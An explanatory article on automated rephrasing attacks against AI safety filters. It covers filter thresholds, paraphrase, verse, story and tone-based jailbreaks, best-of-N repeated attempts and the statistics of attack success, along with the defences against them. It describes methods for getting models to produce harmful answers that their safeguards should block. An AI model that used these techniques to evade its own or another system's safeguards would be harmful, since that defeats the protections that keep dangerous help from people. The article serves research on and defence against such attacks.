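# Automated rephrasing attacks on AI safety filters, and the defences against them

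## What an automated rephrasing attack is

An automated rephrasing attack uses software to reword a forbidden request again and again until an AI system answers it. The targets are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The makers of these models do not want them to help anyone build a weapon or break into a bank. Any measure against such misuse is called a safeguard, and each reworded request that the attacker sends is called an attempt. A jailbreak is an input, written by a person or a program, that draws out an answer the safeguards should have blocked.

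Automation matters because each additional attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Software can send enough rewordings of a request to get one past a safeguard that blocks nearly all of them.

### Where the safeguards sit

Some of the protection comes from refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It works unevenly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and the later Astra model refused 91.5%.

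A filter adds a second check. It is a separate classifier, usually a smaller model, that reads a request, an answer or both and decides whether to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a system with two filters. The input filter reads the request, and the output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway.

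An output filter that checks only the answer can miss harmful content if the user has told the model to write "food flavouring" in place of the name of a chemical reagent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers doing this and addresses it with a filter that checks the answer together with the request that prompted it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the safety document for that family of models, also describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a separate check. OpenAI later reviews suspicious-looking accounts and may restrict or ban them. It also trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the filters, so that the two are less likely to fail on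 the same request.

A blocked request may still get an answer. Anthropic runs filters on every request to its Fable 5 model, and when one fires, a less capable model usually answers instead. The attack has still failed, because a successful attempt has to get past the input filter, the model's refusal training and the output filter, and get the answer the attacker wanted.

### Score, threshold, verdict

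Most filters score each request and flag it if a score reaches a threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter, a classifier for reviewing logged conversations. It gives each request 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and flags the request if *s* ≥ *t*, where *s* is the highest score and *t* is the threshold, 0.5 by default.

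A harmful request that scores below the threshold *t* is a missed attack. A harmless request that scores at or above *t* is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score this high. For a given set of scores, raising *t* to reduce false positives risks missing more attacks, and lowering it to catch more attacks risks more false positives.

Limiting false alarms can mean missing many harmful requests. When Ovalle and colleagues set the threshold so that Iris flagged at most 5% of safe requests on their own benchmark, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall and 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. It caught 93.2% of harmful answers under the same limit, which is a good reason to filter the model's answers as well as the requests sent to it.

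A single accuracy figure can hide all this. On F1, a standard measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5% on requests, close to Iris's 88.8%. But under the 5% limit, it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold removes many correct detections along with the false alarms. The usual threshold of 0.5 is not always the best one either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters on South-East Asian languages and cultures, found that two widely used filters had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1.

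Companies openly accept that stricter filters block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably benign, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

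Retraining a filter can improve it in ways that moving its threshold cannot, because retraining changes the scores. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules and retraining the filter cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. Part of that reduction came from allowing more, and part from the filter getting better at telling benign requests from dangerous ones.

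### Why false positives must be very rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 1,000 harmful ones, and suppose, generously, that its filter catches every harmful one. (These volumes are invented for the example.)

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked each day | Share of all blocks that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 2.6% |
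| 0.05% | 5,000 | 17% |

If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, a person who sends 50 of them a day is blocked two or three times daily. At 0.05%, this happens about once in 40 days. A 5% rate may suit a team that samples old logs for review, but it is far too high for a chatbot.

The two lower rates in the table come from real systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's first system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which they say limited its use, and that its successor refused 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. Both figures count every flagged exchange, harmful or not, but if misuse is as rare as in the example, nearly all of those exchanges are false positives.

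Such a rate is harder to maintain than to choose, because it depends on what the harmless traffic looks like. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of one public collection of harmless chats. On a second collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. At those rates, the service in the example would make 200,000 to 360,000 wrongful blocks a day, instead of the 100,000 its engineers had planned for.

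A company that must avoid blocking many harmless requests has to let doubtful ones through. A rephrasing attack exploits this by rewording a harmful request so that it looks doubtful rather than clearly harmful.

### The attacker

In a 2025 presentation, Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attackers by what they can do and what they know. The rephrasing attacker ranks low on both, because they can only send requests, as any customer can, and have only black-box access, which means they see the system's responses but cannot inspect the system itself. *SRD-GUARD* (2026), which proposes a defence against disguised requests, also assumes black-box access and lists what the attacker cannot access, including the model's parameters, training data, hidden instructions and safety mechanisms.

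Tests often give attackers more than this. OpenAI gave the outside experts who attacked GPT-5.6 the filters' live verdicts and the written reasoning of its safety monitor, neither of which a real attacker would have. Jailbreaks found under those conditions show what a better-informed attacker could do, but an outsider would probably take longer to find them. Outsiders can still learn from any block they can see. Anthropic acknowledged in a statement reposted by Willison (2026) that visible safeguards "can be probed" and therefore have to be robust.

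Besides access, the attacker needs software to reword requests, which today is usually another language model. The attacker also needs a budget, because attempts cost money, take time and put accounts at risk. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before any answer appears, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues recruited people to attack an older pair of filters. The recruits sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious jailbreaks, or about one per 53,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as serious only if the same method worked on more than five of eight target questions, which is harder than getting a single answer.

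The last component is a judge, the model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A reply alone doesn't count as success, because it may be vague or wrong. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, language models wrote a checklist for each question and graded the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items as the answer from a model with no safeguards.

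That standard matters because disguising a request can make the model's answer worse. The same researchers tested two attacks that break a request into fragments and have the model garble its output, using a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the plain questions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Rewording is a lighter disguise because it leaves the model with an ordinary question to answer, but an experiment that counted every non-refusal as a success would still exaggerate the danger.

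### Three kinds of change

Take a harmless request: how to get red wine out of a carpet.

**Character noise** alters words with misspellings, digits in place of letters, and stray spaces or punctuation, as in "r3d w.ine". People and capable models can still read the words easily.

**Rewording that keeps the meaning** replaces the words and the grammar, as in "What lifts a claret stain from a rug?" Nothing about the text looks odd, so the filter has to recognise the request itself.

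**A change of style or framing** makes the request look like a different kind of text. The carpet question might be written as a poem, or as a short story about a hotel cleaner and a trainee. *SRD-GUARD* lists role-play, fictional scenarios, hypothetical settings and indirect instructions as ways to hide a request's purpose. Cunningham and colleagues add metaphors and riddles.

Software can combine all of these rewrites in one attempt, but they call for different defences. A spelling corrector undoes most character noise but doesn't help against a paraphrase. The rewrites also differ in how reliably they preserve the request. Swapping a few letters hardly ever changes what someone is asking for, whereas a story about a hotel cleaner may get a story in reply, with no usable advice about carpets. The further a rewrite strays from the original, the more the result depends on the judge.

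### From spam to language models

Spammers were doing this to mail filters twenty years ago. The commonest filters of the time, known as naive Bayes, gave every word a weight, positive if the word was more frequent in spam and negative if it was more frequent in legitimate mail. The filter added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over all words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

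Spammers lowered a message's total score both by disguising words with large positive weights, as in "vi@gra", and by adding respectable words with negative weights. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer. The spammer looks for the disguise with the smallest penalty that gets past the filter, and uses it only if the penalty is less than the value of a delivered message. One limit on disguise is that the email still has to sell the product.

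Padding worked better when the spammer could learn which messages got through. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts two attacks on his own filter that he had presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words without any feedback, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he put a hidden image in each message to detect whether it had arrived, and used the results to train a second filter. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter. He judged the method impractical, and blocking remote images defeats it.

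A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* showed that adding up to 150 well-chosen words could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, without any feedback from them. When the attacker could send test messages to the filter first, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam to both filters.

Those attacks kept the sales pitch and changed its spelling or the text around it. A language model can rewrite the pitch in any style for very little money, which largely removes the cost that restrains the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini model wrote 300 paraphrases, five for each of 60 attack templates, that made the same requests in different words. The paraphrases were sent to a mock AI service guarded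 by a simple filter that looks for set phrases. The share of attacks that the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions.

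## Why a change of wording can change a filter's verdict

The phrase-matching filter in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* blocked few attacks even before Gemini paraphrased them. In the original wording, it stopped 4 of 20 jailbreak templates and 2 of 8 attempts to extract the service's hidden instructions, so the drops in its block rate after paraphrasing reflect only a handful of requests. The test was also hard on the filter because Gemini had instructions to avoid each original's trigger words, which were all the filter could recognise.

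A filter that only checks for listed phrases is likely to miss a reworded request. AI companies mostly rely on classifiers trained on examples, which can recognise a harmful request even when its exact wording wasn't in those examples. These classifiers still fail on some rewordings because of how they learn.

### What a filter learns from examples

Developers train a filter on many texts labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. Any feature that separates the two groups helps the filter match them, even if it has little to do with harm. If most of the harmful examples name a poison and give a blunt order, and few of the harmless ones do either, the filter can do well by giving weight to those two features. It may then give a low harm score to a request for the same information that doesn't name the poison or use a blunt order.

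Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called the general problem **mismatched generalisation**. A language model first learns from a large and varied collection of text, then goes through safety training on a much smaller and narrower one, so it can read many kinds of text that the safety training never covered. If a harmful request arrives in one of those forms, the model may understand it and answer without refusing. Their clearest example was Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64, but had probably never been trained to refuse requests that looked like it.

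Wei and colleagues wrote about refusal training, but a filter can have the same weakness in a worse form, because it is usually smaller than the model it protects and may be unable to interpret text that the larger model can interpret easily. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the underlying model. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which an attacker exploits conflicts between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. A filter doesn't answer requests, so this weakness mostly concerns the model it protects.

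Later work on refusal training fits this account. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) found that safety-trained models were vulnerable even to natural prompts that nobody had designed as attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation as Wei and colleagues, that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to its patterns. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety training on three kinds of unfinished prompt left a model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

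*GuardrailAgent* (2026) shows the effect in a filter that compares each new request with stored attacks. The filter started with an empty store and learned from the harmful answers its output check caught. After a few examples, it detected nearly all of the attacks from certain fixed templates, because prompts from one template mean much the same thing even when they look different. It did much worse against two methods in which a language model keeps revising the prompt, since those prompts differ more in meaning.

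### The same meaning with a different score

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six openly available filters for this weakness, using two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each filter scored answers from a language model, along with several paraphrases of each answer written by the same model. The researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the filter's verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

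When a filter had confidently scored the original answer as unsafe, a paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the filter. This is the reversal an attacker needs. When the filter had confidently scored the original as safe, a paraphrase reversed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. The difference may arise because these filters treat text as safe unless they detect signs of harm, which a paraphrase can easily remove. The 36% to 75% range is rough, because round figures such as 75% and 60% suggest that few answers were in the unsafe group.

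Some reversals may have been correct, because the paraphrase may have changed the original meaning. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they preserved it. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted as equivalent were close in meaning according to human ratings. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only 6.5% of the pairs that were close in meaning.

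The researchers also wrote two small sets of paraphrases by hand, and the scores still changed with the wording. One filter gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1. It gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The most likely cause of the lower score is the word "unsafe".

When Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten in unfamiliar styles (mock Shakespeare, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk), the filters' verdicts changed in both directions. Even answers the filters had confidently rated safe changed verdict in 6% to 49% of cases. Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21, but gave the pirate version, with "Yo-ho-ho" and "matey", 0.88. These rewrites weren't intended to fool the filters, so an attacker who generates many paraphrases and keeps the ones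 that pass should succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Requests written as poems

The best-known evidence on style comes from a study of refusal training, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025). Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano answered none.

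Twenty poems are weak evidence for a general claim, especially when the people who wrote them wanted them to work. The second part of the study is more convincing. The researchers took 1,200 harmful requests, covering 12 kinds of harm, from a public benchmark and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into verse using the same instructions. They gave every model each request once in prose and once in verse. The success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

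The paper's abstract gives the largest increase over prose as 18 times, but its introduction gives it as three times. The detailed results support the figure of 18 for a single model. They don't support three as the maximum, because the increase across all 25 models was already more than fivefold.

| | Success in prose | Success in verse | Verse ÷ prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 5.3 |
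| DeepSeek models | 9.9% | 72.0% | 7.3 |
| Qwen models | 6.3% | 62.2% | 9.8 |
| OpenAI models | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.9 |
| Anthropic models | 2.1% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Max alone | 2.9% | 55.4% | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.3 |

The effect of verse varied widely between providers. It defeated some companies' refusal training most of the time, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic still refused more than nine in ten requests written in verse. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused verse more often than prose.

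Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. The paper reports strong agreement between their labels. But all three judges were also being tested, and one had written the verse. The paper also counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as an unsafe answer. The 43% is therefore better evidence that the models failed to refuse than that they gave useful help.

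Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that smaller models often refused more, and suggested that these models might not understand what a poem was asking for. That would fit mismatched generalisation, because a model can only answer a disguised request if it understands the disguise. The GPT-5 family follows this pattern. Poems succeeded 6.1% of the time against the full model, 3.7% against mini and 1.5% against nano. The Qwen models show the opposite pattern, with the 32-billion-parameter model answering 69% of the poems and the larger Qwen3-Max answering 55%.

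The study used the providers' default settings. A filter that had seen little verse in training could fail in the same way, but the study did not examine separate filters.

A model that refuses harmful requests written as poems may still answer them in other literary forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) again tested refusal training, this time with harmful requests inside short science-fiction stories, and reported an average success rate of 71.3% across 26 models. The average seems to cover only the ten most successful of the 40 stories, so the rate for the full set was probably lower. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted verse so well, failed on about a third of the stories. The models that refused rarely pointed out the harmful content, which suggests that they were generally cautious about an odd request.

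Newer models can be much harder to fool with a single rewording. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasive rewordings one attempt at a time, without feedback. They succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, because persuasion is a different technique from verse. Progress is also not steady, since the success rate against the later Fable 5.1 was 7.63%.

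### Eleven tones of voice

A rewording can be much simpler than a poem. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) took 512 harmful requests from three public collections and rewrote them in eleven tones, including fearful, curious, flattering, polite and threatening. They made one set of rewrites with fixed templates and a more natural set with GPT-4.1, then sent both to 16 models. This also tested refusal training.

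The headline rise of up to 57 percentage points comes from a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. On HarmBench, one of the collections, the attack success rate against this model rose from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with the natural rewrites. But the higher figure appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked, whereas the original wording was tried only once.

The results for single tones are much lower. On HarmBench, averaged over the models, the original wording succeeded 10.4% of the time. A curious tone succeeded 13.8% of the time, a fearful one 13.2% and a compassionate one 12.2%, while threats succeeded 2.8% of the time and passive-aggressive requests 2.3%. If the paper counts requests consistently, a single well-chosen tone did only slightly better than the original wording, and hostile tones did worse.

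Tone had a larger effect on which requests got through. Of the 13.8% that succeeded in a curious tone, about two thirds had failed in their original wording. Some requests that had originally succeeded must therefore have failed in the curious tone. Blocking a request in one tone gives a defender little assurance that the filter will block it in another.

Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 rewrote each request in a neutral tone before the target model read it. The attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B on HarmBench fell from 63.0% to 14.0%. Removing the tone works when the request is otherwise plain. It may do less against a fictional setting or an assumed role, which a faithful rewrite would have to keep. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences on 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks, many of which used such framings, and found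 that meaning-preserving rewrites by the defender did not help.

### What literary form changes inside a model

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why rewriting a request in verse can get an unsafe answer. They studied refusal training in one model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10% of benchmark requests in prose and 47% in verse.

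They first tested individual poetic devices, using 30 requests that they had in both prose and verse. They removed one device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. No single device was decisive. On average, changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. For instance, removing the rhyme scheme led to refusals for 5 of 30 poems that had succeeded.

Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the rhyme itself was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced explicit words with milder synonyms. Putting the explicit words back into the poems and removing them from the prose changed the outcomes, while swapping words that were already fairly neutral did not. The model's refusals still depended partly on vocabulary, much as the old spam filters' verdicts did, although an accumulation of stylistic oddities also seemed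 to matter.

In the second part of the study, the researchers examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one the model writes. They summarised the attention pattern for each request in 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier told verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others, trained to predict whether the model's answer would be unsafe, were right 67% of the time for prose and 66% for verse. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53% of the poems.

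The model therefore processed poems very differently from prose, but that difference was a poor predictor of whether it would refuse. Teaching a model to recognise poems would probably not be enough, because this model already distinguished them from prose. The evidence covers only attention in one fairly small model, and Sorokoletova and colleagues point out that other parts of the network may carry more of the information about harm.

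### When the rewording loses the request

An attacker can always get past a filter by asking for something harmless. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, rule this out by requiring a valid rewording to keep the original intent. Their condition for a successful attack on a filter is a product of two terms:

success = *K* × *F*

*K* is 1 if the reworded request still asks for the same thing, and *F* is 1 if the filter passes it. If the attacker wants a useful answer, success also depends on *A*, which is 1 if the model's answer does what the original request asked. Each term is otherwise 0, and the attempt fails if any of the three is 0.

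The words that make a request clear to the model often also raise the filter's score. Removing them makes *F* more likely to be 1 and *K* or *A* more likely to be 0. The attacker can only use rewordings that the model can interpret and the filter does not recognise, and very few of these exist if the filter can interpret nearly as much as the model.

Wei and colleagues put replies in a separate "unclear" category if the model had misunderstood the request or gone off topic, for example by explaining how to make a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. The poetry study checked for lost meaning less closely. It discarded fewer than 1% of its automatically generated poems for leaving the original category of harm, but a poem can stay in that category and still lose the detail the request depended on.

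A rewording that gets past one check may not get past the whole filter. In a test of *GuardrailAgent*, GPT-4o-mini replaced words in existing jailbreaks with synonyms to make them look less like the attacks that the defence stores for comparison. More of the jailbreaks then escaped that comparison, but the defence's checks on requests, taken together, caught a larger share than before. A study that measured only the comparison would have counted the rewording as a success.

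Scores from judge models cannot fully establish how often a rewording loses the original request, because the scores also depend on wording. *D-Judge* (2026) raised or lowered a judge model's harm scores by rewriting the answers being scored, even though a separate check found that the rewrites kept the meaning. A reworded request may also draw a differently worded answer, so some of the measured effect of a new style could come from the judge. Even when a rewording preserves the request, it may make the answer less accurate.

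### Why a lower threshold is a costly reply

Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to catch harmful requests whose scores drop when they are reworded, but it can also make the filter flag harmless text. Four texts that Pinneri and Louizos scored with Llama Guard show this. The table subtracts each of their safety scores from 1 to give a harm score, so a higher number means more harmful.

| Text | Harm score |
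|---|---|
| A call to shut people with mental disabilities out of society, in plain words | 0.74 |
| The same call in mock-Shakespearean English | 0.06 |
| "Boom! That's the truth." | 0.39 |
| "Let's move on to another topic." | 0.28 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches the first text and misses the second. Catching both would require a threshold of 0.06 or lower, which would also block the two harmless sentences. The researchers chose these extreme cases as illustrations, but the difficulty is general. Moving a threshold only changes where the filter divides its ranking of texts. Here the ranking itself is wrong, because the filter rates a hateful sentence as less harmful than a change of subject.

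Another cheap response is to flag text that looks unusual. A common measure of this is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words of a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × sum over all *n* words of log P(word | the words before it) )

Perplexity is calculated over tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A perplexity filter suits attacks that add machine-made gibberish to a request. Nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known attack of that kind have a perplexity above 1,000. But a fluent rewording reads like ordinary writing. When Pratap and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on their collection of jailbreaks, it detected none in 3,000 trials. They describe the boundary between attacks and normal text as inverted, which implies that a stricter limit would have blocked harmless requests first.

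A filter that learned to block the styles attackers use would also block harmless requests. Verse would be easy to detect, judging by the 98.5% accuracy in the Qwen experiment, but most people who write to a chatbot in verse want help with a poem. Qi and colleagues therefore train a filter on disguised versions of both harmless and harmful requests, so that it does not learn to treat an unusual format as a sign of harm.

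## How repeated attempts turn a small failure rate into near-certain success

Wherever a company sets its filter's threshold, some harmful rewordings will score below it, and an attacker needs only one of them. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. Each attempt fails with a chance of 1 − *p*, so the chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

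Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts at a request, so *p* = 0.001. A person who tries ten times has a 1% chance of getting through. Software that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance, rising to 95% after about 3,000 attempts.

The figure of 3,000 comes from a rule that works for any small *p*. A 95% chance of success means a 5% chance that every attempt fails, so (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*). The top of that fraction is about −3, and the bottom is about −*p* when *p* is small, so

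attempts needed for a 95% chance ≈ 3 / *p*

If a company cuts *p* tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001, the attacker needs 30,000 attempts instead of 3,000. Software may still be able to send that many, but the attack would cost ten times as much and give the company ten times as many chances to notice it.

The same arithmetic limits what a test can establish. If *N* attempts at a request all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*N*. After 300 failures in a row, *p* could still be nearly 1%, and at that rate an attacker would probably succeed within the next 300 attempts. Testers who send each request once in each form, as in the poetry study, learn almost nothing about the *p* of any single request.

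### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. Repeating an identical request can violate this assumption. A filter normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked request achieves nothing. A language model's answers usually vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model chooses the most likely word at each step, so the same request gets nearly the same answer each time.

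In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the 100 attempts at each request in their own experiment were really one attempt repeated. Their disguise turned a given request into the same text every time, and they were running the target model at temperature 0. Every stored answer was genuine, so nothing looked wrong. The researchers raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment. They now recommend counting the different answers among the *N* attempts and dividing by *N*. In their main tests after the fix, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a problem, though, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same stock refusal each time.

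Near-copies cause a milder form of the same problem. If software writes 1,000 rewordings in 50 groups of 20, and the 20 in each group are so alike that they succeed or fail together, the attacker has made only 50 independent attempts. With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 5%, not the 63% that 1,000 independent attempts would give. Variety therefore matters as much as volume, and an attacker who counts every message as a separate attempt will overestimate the odds.

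Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who studies which rewordings came closest to succeeding can improve the next ones, so *p* rises during the attack.

### When some requests are harder than others

So far *p* has described a single request. A test uses many requests, and its usual result is the attack success rate at *N*, written ASR@*N*, which is the share of requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. For brevity, call such a request broken. Since *p* differs from one request to the next,

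ASR@*N* = 1 − average over all requests of (1 − *p*)^*N*

Calculating this requires knowing both the average *p* and how *p* varies across requests, especially how many have a *p* close to zero.

A common way to describe such a spread is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. The average *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a small *a* means that many requests have a *p* near zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution and obtained an exact formula:

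ASR@*N* = 1 − [Γ(*a* + *b*) × Γ(*b* + *N*)] / [Γ(*b*) × Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, so that Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. When *N* is large, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × *N*^(−*a*)

Feng and colleagues use *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4 in a simulation. With these values, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. After 1,000 attempts, *N*^(−*a*) is 1,000^(−0.4), or 0.063, so ASR@1,000 is 1 − 1.69 × 0.063, or 89%. The table gives exact values and compares them with those for a set of requests that all have the same *p*.

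| Attempts at each request | ASR if *p* is 9.1% for every request | ASR if *p* varies, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% |

(The simpler formula gives 73.2% at 100 attempts and matches the exact one closely from there on.)

A test with one attempt per request would give the same expected result in both cases. But to succeed on 95% of requests, the attacker needs 32 attempts per request in the first case and about 6,600 in the second.

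The hardest requests cause the difference. After *N* attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the requests whose *p* is well above 1/*N* and has broken few of those whose *p* is well below it. In the example, 12% of requests have a *p* below 0.001, and 11% are still unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Once the easy requests are broken, progress depends on how many very hard ones there are. Each further tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 60% of the remaining requests.

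Repeated failure is therefore evidence that a request has a low *p*. In the example, the average *p* is 9% before the attack. Among requests for which all *N* = 1,000 attempts have failed, it is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *N*), or 0.04%. An attacker who wants one particular answer and has already failed 1,000 times should expect to need many more attempts.

An attacker who would accept any harmful answer is much more likely to succeed than one who wants a specific answer. Feng and colleagues show that if each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average *p*. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4, that chance, shown in the table's first column of results, passes 99.9% before the 100th attempt. The slower column applies to an attacker who persists with each request in turn. A company should use that column if it fears a specific answer, such as a working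 recipe for one weapon, and the first column if it fears any lapse at all.

The Beta model also has a pessimistic assumption built into it. No request has a *p* of exactly zero, so ASR@*N* always approaches 100%. If a share *u* of requests is truly unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − *u*. Feng and colleagues provide this version too:

ASR@*N* ≈ (1 − *u*) × {1 − [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × *N*^(−*a*)}

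No finite test can prove that a request belongs to that share, because every attempt can fail whether *p* is zero or one in a billion.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

In December 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues published *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the best-known demonstration of repeated attempts. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench to a model up to 10,000 times, stopping once an answer counted as harmful. For each attempt, software altered the text at random using only character noise (scrambled letters, random capitals and changed characters), without learning from earlier failures.

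Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159, when the researchers asked each once in plain text. When they added noise and asked repeatedly, the rate rose to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, in a run that cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate after 10,000 noisy attempts, at 50%, up from 0% for a single plain request.

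Some requests were much harder than others, as the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. If every request had had the same *p*, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a *p* of about 0.5%, and 10,000 attempts would have succeeded on every request. Instead, 22% of the requests still failed. Largely the same requests tended to be hard for every model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at between 0.6 and 0.8.

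The 0.6% and 78% results differ in both the number of attempts and the text sent. To separate these effects, the researchers sent each plain request 500 times. This barely helped at temperature 0, as expected with identical requests. It helped more at temperature 1. But adding noise to the text still succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests in the same number of attempts, depending on the model, so most of the gain came from varying the text.

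The judging was lenient in that an answer counted if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. But people reviewed every answer that the automatic judge flagged, a strict check that few studies of this size have made.

These success rates are out of date because the models are two years old, and the experiment mostly tested refusal training. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The attack did get past two stronger defences built on a Llama model, with success rates of 52% and 67%, and the version of the paper published in 2025 reports that it also defeated OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

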